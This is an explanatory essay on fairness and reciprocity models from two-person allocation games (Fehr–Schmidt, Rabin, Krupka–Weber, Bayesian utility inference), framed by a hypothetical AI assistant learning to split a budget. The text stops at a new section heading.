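# Learning fairness and reciprocity norms from two-person allocation games, across cultures and over time

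## The games, and what it means to learn a norm from them

A dyadic allocation game is an experiment in which two people's payoffs depend on how one or both of them choose to divide a resource or pass it on. Economists and anthropologists have long used such games to study fairness and reciprocity (making a sacrifice to return kindness with kindness or harm with harm), and AI researchers now use the same kind of data to teach machines how to share. Suppose two colleagues ask an AI assistant to divide a joint budget of $1,000 between their projects. The assistant has been given no rule, only a large file of records, each showing how one person split a sum of money with another. If the most common entry is an equal split, should each colleague get $500?

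That depends on why the people in the file split the money as they did, and the file holds only the amounts. Some may have liked equality. Others may have followed local custom, or feared that the other person would reject a smaller share. Judging how much the amounts can reveal requires knowing the rules of the game.

### Four games with a stake of 10

The Roots of Human Sociality Project's *Session Instructions and Scripts* sets out the rules in unusual detail because the project's anthropologists and economists had to explain the same games to herders, foragers and wage labourers. In its dictator game, Player 1 receives $10 to divide with an anonymous Player 2 from the same community. Player 1 can give any whole number of dollars from 0 to 10, which Player 2 keeps. While the researcher or an assistant looks away, Player 1 pushes Player 2's share across a line drawn on the table. Someone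 who cares only about money gives nothing. Player 2 cannot respond, so Player 1 cannot be giving money to avoid a refusal. Ensminger and Henrich, in *Introduction, Project History, and Guide to the Volume*, call this game "the closest thing we have to a pure measure of fairness".

The ultimatum game adds a veto. Player 1, now the proposer, offers part of the $10, and Player 2, the responder, accepts or rejects. If the proposer offers $2 and the responder accepts, the proposer keeps $8 and the responder gets $2. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. A responder who wants only money accepts any positive offer, so one who rejects $2 is giving up that money to deprive the proposer of $8. Ensminger and Henrich treat that sacrifice as the price people will pay to punish an offer they think unfair. The veto also makes the proposer's motives harder to identify, since a proposer may offer more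 out of generosity or only to avoid rejection. To separate these motives, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, ran both games and compared the offers. If fairness alone motivated proposers, removing the veto should not change their offers.

In the trust game, the second player can send something back. EconPort (2006), an economics teaching site, gives an example in which both players start with $10. The first player sends all $10, the experimenter triples it, and the second player then has $40 while the first has nothing. Any return between $10 and $30 leaves both players at least as well off as they were at the start, but the second player does not have to return anything. A purely selfish second player keeps all $40. A first player who expects this sends nothing, and each goes home with $10 when they could have shared $40. The Roots of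 Human Sociality Project's *Script* for the trust game follows the same outline, but each player starts with $4 and the first player has only five possible amounts to send.

It can be hard to tell whether a return expresses reciprocity or a taste for equality. Suppose the first player sends 5 of the 10, so that the players hold 5 and 25. A return of 10 repays a kindness and also brings both players to 15, so either motive could explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a variant by Erte Xiao and Cristina Bicchieri that separates the two motives. They gave the first player twice the second player's starting money, so that after the transfer the second player could keep payoffs equal only by returning nothing.

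The third-party punishment game brings in an outsider. Players 1 and 2 play a dictator game with $10, and a Player 3, who has $5 of her own, may pay $1 to take $3 away from Player 1. If Player 1 keeps 8 and gives 2, and Player 3 punishes, the three of them go home with 5, 2 and 4. The responder in an ultimatum game who rejects a low offer has suffered the slight herself. Player 3 has not, and she gains nothing by stepping in, which is why Ensminger and Henrich take her payment as evidence of a willingness to uphold local norms. (If Player 1 kept less than $3, the fine would put him in debt, so in that case the researchers simply pay him nothing.)

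The usual versions of all four games are anonymous, and the players meet only once. In *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2023) explain that people outside the laboratory often treat others well because they expect a favour later or want a good reputation, and a single anonymous encounter removes both motives. They add that it may also remove parts of social life that shape how people treat each other. They also note that the rules fix how many dollars each person takes home, but economists have to infer the players' preferences over those dollars, usually by fitting a utility formula.

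The project's *Game Procedures and Protocols* sets the stake at roughly one day's minimum wage in the local community so that the money matters to players. It also requires tests of understanding before play and forbids sham offers.

The budget assistant has to make what economists call a spectator choice, a decision about how to divide money between two other people when the decider has no stake. Nobody in these games is in quite that position. Dictators, proposers and trust-game players decide about their own money, and even the outsider has to pay to intervene. A dictator who keeps $7 and gives $3 may think that giving $5 would have been fairer, but that fairness was not worth the extra $2. An assistant that copied this split would have to decide which colleague to treat as the dictator, and it could not learn that from the record. To learn a norm it can apply to both colleagues, it needs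 to know why the dictator chose those amounts.

### Asking for the whole plan in advance

In the plain version of the ultimatum game, a researcher learns only whether each responder accepted the offer she received. If the offer was 5, the researcher doesn't find out whether she would have accepted 2. The strategy method avoids this problem by asking her, before she knows the offer, which of the possible offers she would accept.

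In the Roots of Human Sociality Project's version, the proposer's offer lies face down on a slip of paper while the researcher asks the responder whether she would accept or reject each of the eleven possible offers, from 10 down to 0. The researcher then turns over the slip, and her answer for that amount is binding. If a responder seems to be bargaining, the script has the researcher remind her that her answers cannot change the offer already written down. A responder who accepts 3 and above but rejects 2, 1 and 0 has revealed her threshold in one sitting. Because the list includes 8, 9 and 10, it also shows whether she would reject an offer that seems suspiciously large. Player 3 in the punishment game goes through a similar list, saying whether she would pay to punish each possible division.

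Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, trace the strategy method to the economist Reinhard Selten, who proposed it in 1967. In his version, subjects first played the game in the ordinary way until they understood it, then wrote out a complete strategy, which they could discuss with the experimenters and revise. Most researchers now only ask subjects to list their conditional decisions. The method is attractive because it produces more data. Brandts and Charness cite a game with 66 pairs of players in which only five first movers passed the decision on to their partners. The strategy method yielded 66 observations of how second movers choose, where direct responses would have yielded five.

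On the standard game-theoretic view, the two methods should produce the same decisions. Critics object that a person working calmly through a list of hypothetical offers may be more forgiving, or simply less angry, than someone who has just received an insulting one. They call the hypothetical method "cold" for that reason. For anyone training a system on such records, stated plans and live reactions are therefore different kinds of data, and a file that mixes them should mark which is which.

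### Four readings of an offer of 5

In one entry in the assistant's file, a proposer in an ultimatum game had $10 and offered $5. At least four things could have led to that offer.

She may give 5 because she dislikes having more than the other person, in which case she would do so even if nobody else did and nobody could refuse. Economists call this a social preference, the weight a person gives to another's payoff or to the gap between the two payoffs.

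She may be following a descriptive norm, which is what people in her group usually do. On this reading, she has no strong view about equality. Equal splits are the custom, and custom is a decent guide in an odd game run by a visiting researcher. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, describe the reasoning behind such conformity as a shortcut: if everyone is doing it, it is probably sensible.

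Or she may be following an injunctive norm, meaning what people in her group think one ought to do. She might prefer to keep 8 and know that many of her neighbours would, but she believes they would disapprove if she did, and she cares about that.

The remaining possibility is a strategic guess about the responder. Suppose she wants as much money as she can get, and believes that responders always accept 5, accept 4 seven times in ten, and accept 3 four times in ten. Offering 5 earns her $5 for certain. Offering 4 earns 6 × 0.7 = $4.20 on average, and offering 3 earns 7 × 0.4 = $2.80. Her best offer is 5, and fairness plays no part in her choice. If she came to believe that responders accept 4 nine times in ten, offering 4 would earn 6 × 0.9 = $5.40 on average, and she would lower her offer to 4.

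The four proposers look identical in the file. They come apart when something changes, as the table shows for somewhat caricatured versions of each.

| Why she offers 5 | The responder loses the veto | She learns that most people here offer 2 | She learns that most people here think 2 is the right offer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal preference | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Descriptive norm | 5, if the same custom applies | 2 | 5 |
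| Injunctive norm | 5, if the same rule applies | 5 | 2 |
| Strategic guess | 0 | Less, if she infers that responders accept less | Less, if she infers that responders accept less |

Real people mix these motives, and news about what others do can change what the strategist does as well as the conformist. The two kinds of norm are also easy to confuse because, as Cialdini and colleagues point out, what people approve of is often what they typically do. The difference is clearer with littering than with money. In one experiment, Cialdini's team covered the floor of a parking garage with handbills, cigarette butts and paper cups. A visitor could see that people littered there, while knowing that people in general disapprove of littering.

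Some philosophers think that a social norm needs both elements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bicchieri holds that people prefer to follow a norm if they expect enough others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and believe that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). If either expectation is missing, the same person may behave quite differently. This dependence on expectations distinguishes a social norm from a social preference, which is a stable disposition. It also means that the proposer in the injunctive row of the table might well stop offering 5 if she learned that nobody else follows the norm.

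A norm can shape behaviour even when people rarely do what it prescribes. The encyclopedia cites Colin Turnbull's 1972 report on the Ik, who were starving and hunted alone to avoid having to share their prey, as a norm required. A record of how they divided meat would show very little sharing, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that they had no such norm.

### Learning a norm and writing one down

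A developer who wants the assistant to divide budgets fairly could skip the file and write a rule to divide them equally. The two colleagues can read the rule and object before the assistant divides any money. The rule works poorly when one colleague raised most of the money, or when one project cannot run on less than $700. The developer can add a clause for each such case, but has to think of the case first.

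The alternative is to have the system learn from behaviour. It looks for a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes, that would make sense of the recorded choices, and then applies it to new cases. Methods that infer a reward function this way are called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The hope is that people's choices contain distinctions about effort, need or who asked first that nobody has managed to put into words. Humans seem to acquire much of their sense of fairness without a rulebook. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), people identify, adopt and enforce the norms of their communities from an early age, and those norms can guide behaviour without anyone having codified them.

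But a system that learns from choices learns from everything that went into them. Suppose that most of the equal splits in the assistant's file are ultimatum offers, and that most of the proposers were afraid of a refusal. The assistant has then learned roughly how much it takes to keep the other party from refusing. Applied to the two colleagues, that lesson could mean giving more to whichever of them is more likely to complain. Because this rule would be part of a fitted formula and not written down, it would be much harder to spot than a bad sentence in a list of instructions.

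### Whose choices, and when

Even with better inference about motives, two difficulties would remain. One is that most experimental data come from populations that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD). *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), a review of research across the behavioural sciences, criticises the habit of publishing broad claims about human psychology based only on such samples, often on the unstated assumption that these subjects represent the species as well as any others would. A learning system can overgeneralise in the same way without making that assumption. If nine in ten records come from university students in rich countries, a formula that fits the data well on average will mostly describe those students.

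The other difficulty is that norms vary by place and time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that what counts as fair often depends on culture and on the situation, and that a norm can also change within one place, sometimes abruptly, as when smoking in public without asking went from ordinary to unacceptable. A file compiled before such a change would accurately record what people did but would be a poor guide to what the two colleagues now expect of each other.

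## Models of fairness and reciprocity

A utility function gives every possible outcome a score, and the person it describes picks the outcome with the highest score. For someone who cares only about money, the score is the number of dollars she takes home. To explain why people give money away or destroy it, economists have added other terms to the function. Some models include the gap between the two payoffs, others how kindly the other player behaved, and others what other people would think of the act. Any of these models can produce an offer of $5, so comparing the choices they rule out is more useful.

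### Disliking unequal payoffs

The best-known formula comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*. It describes inequality aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs. For two players it reads:

U = own payoff − α × (amount behind) − β × (amount ahead)

A player who has less than the other loses α units of utility for every dollar of the gap, and a player who has more loses β. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, because people seem to mind being behind more than being ahead. They also keep β between 0 and 1, because someone with a β of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar just to be less far ahead of a poorer partner, which they found very implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A player with an α of 4 would pay $1 to reduce a richer player's payoff by $1.25, and they think that a few people are like that.

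When a dictator with $10 gives away a dollar, she has one less and the recipient has one more, so the gap between them narrows by two. This changes her utility by 2β − 1. If β is below 0.5, every gift makes her worse off, so she keeps all $10. If β is above 0.5, she gives until the split is equal and then stops, because a sixth dollar would cost her money and also put her behind. At exactly 0.5, she is indifferent between all gifts from $0 to $5.

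The responder's choice in the ultimatum game depends on α. Suppose the proposer offers her a share s of the total, and s is less than one half. She would be behind by 1 − 2s, so accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s). Rejecting leaves both players with nothing, which scores zero. She therefore accepts only if

s ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, pooled results from 40 articles and found an average α of 0.467, which gives an acceptance threshold of 0.467/1.934, or about 24%. With $10 at stake, a responder with this α refuses $2, which would score 2 − 0.467 × 6 = −0.80, and accepts $3, which scores 3 − 0.467 × 4 = 1.13. A larger α raises the threshold, but it always stays below one half.

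When an offer is above half, the responder is ahead and β applies. An offer of $8 leaves her $6 ahead, so accepting scores 8 − 6β, which is more than 2 for any β below 1. She could make the payoffs equal only by rejecting the offer and giving up her $8. No responder in the model does this, although experimenters have recorded rejections of such offers in some small-scale societies.

A proposer whose β is above 0.5 offers half, as she would in the dictator game. One whose β is lower wants to keep as much as she can, so she offers exactly the responder's threshold if she knows it. (If she doesn't, she has to weigh a bigger share against a bigger risk of refusal.) So a person with a β of 0.3 who faces the responder just described offers $3 in the ultimatum game and nothing in the dictator game, even though her preferences are the same in both.

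Fehr and Schmidt wanted the formula to explain why people who look fair when they bargain in pairs look selfish in markets. They discuss an experiment by Werner Güth and colleagues in which one proposer faced several responders, any one of whom could take the deal. By the fifth round, the average offer had fallen to 15% of the money, and 71% of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero. Inequality aversion can account for this. If a responder expects a rival to accept 3% of the money, her refusal won't stop the proposer from keeping 97%, so she may as well try to get the 3%. The same α that makes her reject a low offer in a two-person game has almost no effect here.

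The model explains a lot with two parameters, but its penalty for inequality grows in proportion to the gap, so it predicts that a dictator with $10 will give either $0 or $5. Plenty of real dictators give $2 or $3. Nunnari and Pozzi make this objection, and Fehr and Schmidt had already noticed that some dictator experiments didn't fit. The usual repair is to let the dislike of inequality grow faster than the gap. Suppose a dictator loses 0.1 times the amount she is ahead plus 0.05 times its square. Keeping everything then scores 10 − 1 − 5 = 4, an equal split scores 5, and giving $3 scores 7 − 0.4 − 0.8 = 5.8, the best she can do. The model can then predict intermediate gifts, but it has another parameter to estimate.

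A more basic objection is that people may care about the total payoff rather than equality. Fehr and Charness describe an experiment in which Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin had students choose between 400 for each player and 375 for themselves with 750 for the other player. Half chose the second option, giving up 25 to end up 375 behind, which nobody with a positive α would do. Charness and Rabin proposed a utility function in which people value their own payoff, the total payoff and the payoff of whoever has least. A person with these preferences never gains utility from reducing the other player's payoff, so the function alone cannot explain why responders reject low offers.

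The early evidence that people care about the total payoff came largely from students, many of them studying economics. Fehr and Charness cite work showing that people outside economics put substantially more weight on equality. They also report that, in samples that took the same kind of test, 7% to 12% of students were classified as inequality averse, against 23% to 68% of people in broad population samples. I don't think these ranges settle the dispute, but they do make it risky to generalise from students in either direction.

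### Rewarding kindness and punishing unkindness

Both of these formulas depend only on the final payoffs, so a responder offered $2 out of $10 should react the same way whatever else the proposer could have offered. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, found instead that rejection rates for the same offer varied systematically with the proposer's alternatives, and were higher when she had passed up a more generous offer.

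*Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (Rabin, 1993) introduced into economic theory the idea that people respond to intentions. To model reciprocity, Rabin measures a player's kindness as the amount she gives the other player minus the midpoint between the most and the least she could have given (leaving out options that are needlessly bad for both), divided by the full range of amounts she could have given. Suppose a proposer expects the responder to accept and can offer only $2 or $5. The midpoint is $3.50 and the range is $3, so offering $2 has a kindness of −0.5. If she can offer only $2 or nothing, the midpoint is $1 and the range is $2, so the same $2 offer has a kindness of +0.5.

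Models based on intentions, such as Rabin's, are hard to use because kindness depends on what each player believes the other will do, and a record of choices doesn't include those beliefs. Fehr and Schmidt agreed that intentions matter but left them out to keep their model tractable. They wanted to study markets and groups, while Rabin's model covered only two-player games in which both players move at once.

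Intentions do not fully explain reciprocity either. *A theory of reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2006) describes an experiment in which a random device sometimes chose the first player's move. When it did, the second players' rewards and punishments were significantly weaker, but most people still reciprocated to some extent. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) likewise found that their data were consistent with models that combined intentions and payoffs, but not with models based on only one of them.

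Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, combine them in a way that avoids beliefs altogether. They build on the Charness–Rabin approach of writing utility as a weighted average of the two payoffs:

U = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × other's payoff

When the player is ahead, w equals β. When she is behind, it equals −α. With nothing more added, this is the Fehr–Schmidt formula rearranged. Bruhin and colleagues then add a number γ to w if the other player has just been kind, and a number δ, normally negative, if the other player has just been unkind. (They use the letter α for the weight itself, so a positive α in their results means generosity towards someone richer, where in Fehr and Schmidt's it means envy.)

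Suppose Ana must choose between keeping $8 while Ben gets $2, and keeping $7 while Ben gets $3. The second option costs her $1 and gives Ben $1 more, so she chooses it only if w is above 0.5. Suppose also that her parameters are those that Bruhin and colleagues estimated for the most generous group in their sample: β = 0.463, γ = 0.151 and δ = −0.053.

In one version, Ben could have imposed a split of $5 each. He let Ana choose instead, which makes her better off and him worse off whatever she does. That was kind, so w rises to 0.614 and she passes him the dollar. In another version, Ben could have imposed $9 for Ana and $2 for himself. He gave that up for a chance at $3, which leaves Ana worse off whatever she does, so w falls to 0.410 and she keeps the dollar. The Fehr–Schmidt formula gives the same answer in both versions because Ana chooses between the same payoffs.

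If Ben had made no earlier move, w would be 0.463 and Ana would also keep the dollar, so only his kindness changes her choice in this example. If giving him a dollar cost her only 80 cents, the cut-off for w would be 0.444, so she would give if he had made no earlier move and refuse after his unkind act.

In the experiment behind these numbers, which used the same structure, Swiss university students chose between pairs of allocations, sometimes with no earlier move and sometimes after another player had given up a third allocation. Reciprocity mattered less than the payoffs themselves. The average student who was ahead would pay about 33 cents to give the other player a dollar, and at most 50 cents after a kind act. When the same students returned three months later, the average γ fell from 0.072 to 0.029, while α, β and δ hardly changed. About half of the students belonged to a moderately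 generous group that did not reward kindness at all.

One weakness of the approach is that γ and δ are either on or off, as the researcher decides, so a small favour counts as much as a large one. Bruhin and colleagues did check that their students saw the moves as kind or unkind, but the model still made some wrong predictions about behaviour in other games. About a tenth of the students put no positive weight on anyone else's payoff, so the model predicted that they would never repay trust, but they did when the cost was moderate. Bruhin and colleagues suspect that kindness is more noticeable in some games than in others, and argue that researchers need to measure how strongly players perceive it. That seems right, though measuring perceived kindness brings back some of the difficulty that the on-off switch was meant to avoid.

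### Doing what others think appropriate

Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, bring injunctive norms into the utility function by scoring how appropriate others judge each act to be:

U = value of money + norm weight × appropriateness

Each action has an appropriateness score from −1 to 1, and two actions with the same payoffs can have different scores. A person whose norm weight is zero chooses the action that pays them the most.

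Explaining behaviour by norms can become circular, because a researcher can always say that the norm must have changed when behaviour changes. Krupka and Weber avoid this by measuring appropriateness separately, with people who never play the game. They gave 199 participants a description of a dictator game and asked them to rate every possible action on a four-point scale, from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". A participant earned a bonus of $5 or $10 if her rating of a randomly drawn action matched the most common rating in her session. She therefore had a reason to predict the others' ratings rather than report her own opinion, and a shared sense of what is proper is the natural basis for such predictions. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral option because people might have converged on it simply because it was in the middle.

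Krupka and Weber used two versions of the dictator game with the same possible final payoffs. In the giving version, the dictator starts with $10 and the other player with nothing. In the taking version, each starts with $5, and the dictator may give away some of her money or take some of the other player's. The table shows the average appropriateness ratings for the splits that leave the dictator with at least half. The last two columns show the utility of a dictator who values one point of appropriateness at $2.90.

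| Final split (dictator, other) | Rating, giving version | Rating, taking version | Utility, giving version | Utility, taking version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 | 7.68 | 7.39 |
| $9, $1 | −0.64 | −0.83 | 7.14 | 6.59 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 | 6.72 | 6.06 |
| $7, $3 | −0.16 | −0.38 | 6.54 | 5.90 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 | 6.41 | 5.74 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 7.52 | 7.70 |

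This dictator keeps all $10 in the giving version and splits equally in the taking version. Models based on final payoffs cannot produce that switch, since the payoffs are the same. Krupka and Weber predicted from the ratings that more people would choose the equal split in the taking version, and that more of those who didn't would take everything. They then had other students play for real money, and also analysed data from earlier dictator experiments. The ratings accounted for most of the changes in behaviour between versions, and people were willing to give up roughly $5 to do something appropriate instead of something inappropriate.

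The table also shows that if dollars count one for one, no norm weight makes a gift of $2 or $3 the best choice in either version, so the all-or-half problem returns. Krupka and Weber allow for some randomness in people's choices, which accounts for an occasional $3 gift but doesn't explain why someone would prefer it.

Another worry is that people might bias their ratings in their own favor, with dictators excusing low gifts and recipients condemning them. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, collected ratings separately from dictators, recipients and people with no stake. The ratings did not depend on the rater's role.

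Inequality aversion needs only the payoffs to predict behavior in a new game, while the norm-based model needs a new set of ratings whenever the available actions change. Krupka and Weber reply that the norm weight is fairly constant across dictator games, so a researcher only has to collect the ratings. The ratings also measure only injunctive norms, so the model needs another term for what others do before it can describe a person who would stop giving on learning that nobody else gives.

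The norm-based model has one clear advantage for the budget assistant, which is that it can compare divisions in which the assistant gets nothing. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, players compare themselves with each of the others and don't care about inequality among those others. An assistant that receives nothing is behind by $1,000 in total however it divides the money, so every division gets the same score. A developer could take the assistant out of the formula and penalise the gap between the colleagues, but the published values of α and β describe how people feel about their own position and may be a poor guide to the size of that penalty. The norm-based model uses ratings of appropriateness instead, and raters can judge a spectator's decision as easily as a dictator's.

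The developer would still have to choose whose answers the raters try to match. In Krupka, Weber and colleagues' *When in Rome* (2022), participants born inside and outside the United States rated tipping and punctuality, on which countries are known to differ. Some tried to match the answers of a random participant from their own university, and others tried to match those of a participant born in a particular country.

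## How motives are inferred from choices, and where the inference is ambiguous

A utility function predicts choices from motives. To infer motives, an analyst works in reverse, looking for the motives that would have made the observed choices likely. The usual method is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a probability for each possible set of weights in the utility function, then shifts probability towards the sets that predicted the observed choices well. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, call their version the Utility Bayesian Model. They use it to measure people's preferences and to describe how people guess each other's.

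### One update, step by step

The data come from binary dictator games, in which a chooser picks one of two fixed allocations and the other player has no say. Suppose Carla can take 5 points and leave a stranger 1, or take 4 and leave the stranger 4. An observer assumes that her utility is her own payoff plus w times the stranger's, and considers three values of w. At −0.5 she prefers the stranger to get fewer points, at 0 she doesn't care how many the stranger gets, and at 0.5 she values the stranger's points half as much as her own. Before Carla chooses, the observer assigns these values prior probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%.

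People sometimes choose the option they like less, so the observer also needs a rule that turns utilities into probabilities. The most common one is the softmax rule:

P(A) = e^(U(A)/τ) / (e^(U(A)/τ) + e^(U(B)/τ))

If two options have equal utility, the chooser has a 50% chance of picking each, and she becomes more likely to pick the better one as the difference in utility grows. The temperature τ sets the amount of noise in her choices. She almost always picks the better option when τ is very low, and picks it only about half the time when τ is very high.

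If τ = 1 and w = 0.5, the (5, 1) option scores 5.5 and the (4, 4) option scores 6, so Carla picks (4, 4) with a probability of 62%. If w is 0 instead, the scores are 5 and 4, and the probability falls to 27%. If she picks (4, 4), the observer multiplies each prior probability by the chance that Carla would have made this choice, then divides each product by their total (33.6%) so that the results add up to 100%.

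| Weight on the stranger's payoff (w) | Prior | Chance of choosing (4, 4) | Prior × chance | Updated probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 20% | 7.6% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 26.9% | 13.4% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 62.2% | 18.7% | 55.5% |

The observer uses the updated probabilities as the prior for Carla's next choice. If she faced the same two options again, the observer would give her a 46% chance of choosing (4, 4), up from 34%.

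Noisier choices slow the learning. With τ = 3, the same choice would raise the probability that w is 0.5 from 30% to only 38%. Stanley and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with programmed choosers. After 24 choices, the inferred and true weights on the other's payoff correlated at 0.89 overall, but the inference was clearly worse for the noisiest choosers.

The full model works the same way but has more parameters, including separate weights for being behind and being ahead. The absolute size of these weights can't be inferred from choices alone, because the softmax rule depends only on the ratio of utility to temperature. Doubling every weight and the temperature together leaves the predictions unchanged.

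### What the model found

Stanley and colleagues first tested whether the model describes how people read others. They had 83 participants watch four programmed choosers and predict their next choices. One chooser maximised the total payoff, one its own payoff, one its lead over the other player, and one tried to lose points. The model's score works out to an average probability of 65% per prediction for the participant's actual answer. The best of more than 15,000 rival models, which sorted choosers into a few fixed types, comes out at about 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. So people seem to place others on a scale and adjust that placement gradually, at least in this task.

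In the second experiment, 73 undergraduates played with each other for course credit, alternating between choosing and predicting. Each of the four payoffs in a game was a random whole number from 1 to 5, so 625 different games were possible. Stanley and colleagues compared 526 candidate utility functions on the results. The top-ranked function has seven parameters: weights on one's own payoff, the other's payoff, being behind and being ahead, and three exponents that let large amounts count more or less than proportionally. The Fehr–Schmidt formula ranked 292nd.

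That ranking probably favours complicated formulas. The criterion penalises extra parameters, but it counts only seven for the winner, even though seven were fitted for each participant. If every fitted parameter counted, the best four-parameter formula would beat the winner, even under the more lenient of the two criteria that Stanley and colleagues report. The four-parameter formula gives inequality the same weight whichever player is ahead. Stanley and colleagues also found that a different seven-parameter formula, which measures gains and losses from the middle payoff of 3, fitted 37 of the 73 participants better.

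Stanley and colleagues' main result is that people weight their own payoff about nine times as heavily as a stranger's. This figure is the average of individual ratios for only the 30 participants whose weights were both positive. People who put almost no weight on the stranger can raise such an average sharply. For example, ratios of 3 to 1 and 40 to 1 average 21.5 to 1. When Stanley and colleagues instead averaged the share of total weight that these 30 people put on themselves, they got 0.755, or roughly 3 to 1. The ratio also changes with the size of the gains because of the model's exponents. With the average exponents, a person whose weights are 9 to 1 values a one-point gain for herself nine times as much as a one-point gain for the stranger, but she values a four-point gain for herself only about 4.4 times as much as a four-point gain for the stranger.

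Stanley and colleagues also found that people minded being ahead more than being behind. The average weights were 0.26 and 0.02, and about two thirds of choosers had the larger weight on being ahead. When the same participants predicted choices, they tended to expect the opposite. Because the finding contradicts Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that the weight on being behind (α) is at least as large as the weight on being ahead (β), Stanley and colleagues checked it with two simpler models that had no exponents. The model with the larger β fitted better when self-interest was strong and concern for the stranger was weak, as most participants' estimates indicated. The model with the larger α fitted better when self-interest was weak and concern was strong. Which weight appears larger therefore depends on how much of people's generosity the formula attributes to plain concern for the other player.

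The sample was small, and the players had eight seconds for each decision. They might also meet again, so a player could have been generous in the hope of a return, or harsh to punish an earlier choice. Stanley and colleagues tested how well their method recovered the parameters of simulated players. The correlation between true and estimated values was above 0.8 for the weights on the two payoffs, 0.71 for being behind and 0.60 for being ahead, but below 0.4 for two of the exponents. Estimates for individual players are therefore rough, although the averages held up better in a further check.

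### The same parameters in 40 articles

The meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi covers 289 estimates of α and β from 40 articles. The average α is 0.467 (95% interval 0.302 to 0.642), and the average β is 0.331 (95% interval 0.266 to 0.396). Nunnari and Pozzi say they cannot conclude that α is larger than β. In 83 of the 140 pairs in which a study estimated both parameters, α was no greater than β.

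The estimates depend heavily on whether people made individual choices, as in dictator games, or played strategic games, such as ultimatum games.

| Task | Average α (being behind) | Average β (being ahead) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual choices | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Strategic games | 0.83 | 0.23 |

The order of α, the dislike of being behind, and β, the dislike of being ahead, flips between strategic games and individual choices. Stanley and colleagues used an individual choice task, so their result is less anomalous than it seems beside Fehr and Schmidt's assumption. Nunnari and Pozzi think that α in strategic games also captures reciprocity. If a responder rejects $2 because the proposer was greedy, a formula without a term for greed makes the rejection look like a strong dislike of being behind. Nunnari and Pozzi also suggest that β is higher in individual choices because the chooser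 alone creates the gap and may care how that looks.

Estimates also vary between populations. The average β was 0.48 in studies from Southern Europe, including Turkey, and 0.28 in those from Northern Europe and from the United States. These studies differed in other ways, so nationality may not explain the gap. A developer who combined α from ultimatum games in one country with β from dictator games in another might get a formula that doesn't describe anyone in either country.

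### Two people whom ordinary splits cannot separate

Even with one task and one population, choices may not reveal the motive. Suppose Dev's utility is his own payoff plus 0.6 times the other person's. Elif puts no direct weight on the other person's payoff, but she dislikes being ahead, with a β of 0.3. Each has $10 to divide with a stranger.

When Dev passes a dollar to the stranger, his utility changes by −1 + 0.6 = −0.4. When Elif passes a dollar, she loses $1 and the gap narrows by $2, so her utility changes by −1 + 0.3 × 2, which is also −0.4. As long as they stay ahead, every one-for-one transfer lowers their utility by the same amount, and at the same temperature they make the same mistakes equally often. Their motives are therefore not identifiable from these splits, meaning that an analyst could not tell from any amount of such data which of the two made the choices. Stanley and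 colleagues make this objection to the standard dictator game, where the total is fixed, so giving money to the other player and reducing the gap are the same act.

The two come apart when a gift is worth more to the recipient than it costs the giver. Offer each of them a choice between (8, 2) and (7, 4), with their own payoff first:

- Dev scores 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 9.2 for the first and 7 + 0.6 × 4 = 9.4 for the second, so he gives.
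- Elif scores 8 − 0.3 × 6 = 6.2 for the first and 7 − 0.3 × 3 = 6.1 for the second, so she keeps.

One such choice is still weak evidence, because with τ = 1, Dev picks (7, 4) 55% of the time and Elif 48%. If all the payoffs were ten times larger and the noise stayed the same, the figures would be 88% and 27%, and a handful of choices would usually be enough to tell them apart.

The price of giving also has to fall in the right range to tell Dev and Elif apart while they are ahead. Dev gives if each dollar he gives up brings the other person more than $1.67, and Elif's cut-off is $2.33, so their choices differ only between those values. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), a review of models of social behaviour, describes dictator games in which Andreoni and Miller varied the cost of giving the other person a dollar from 25 cents to $3. At $1, $2 or $3, both would keep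 everything. At 50 cents, only Dev would give. At 25 cents, both would start giving, but Elif would stop once the payoffs were equal and Dev would continue.

Varying the price of giving is not always enough to tell two motives apart. Femi, who has a β of 0.375, scores any outcome that leaves him ahead as 0.625 times his own payoff plus 0.375 times the other person's. That is 0.625 times Dev's score, so the two rank all such outcomes identically, whatever giving costs. Their choice probabilities could match too, because a difference in temperature can offset the difference in scale. To separate them, the analyst has to observe choices in which they are behind. Offered (4, 6) or (3, 9), Dev gives up $1 so that a richer person gets $3 more, while Femi keeps the dollar if he also dislikes being behind.

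Random payoffs are useful for this reason. Across the 625 games, giving costs the chooser a little in some and a lot in others, and the chooser is sometimes ahead of the other player and sometimes behind. A file of ordinary $10 splits, like the budget assistant's, lacks this variety, and more records of the same kind would not help.

### Offers made under threat of refusal

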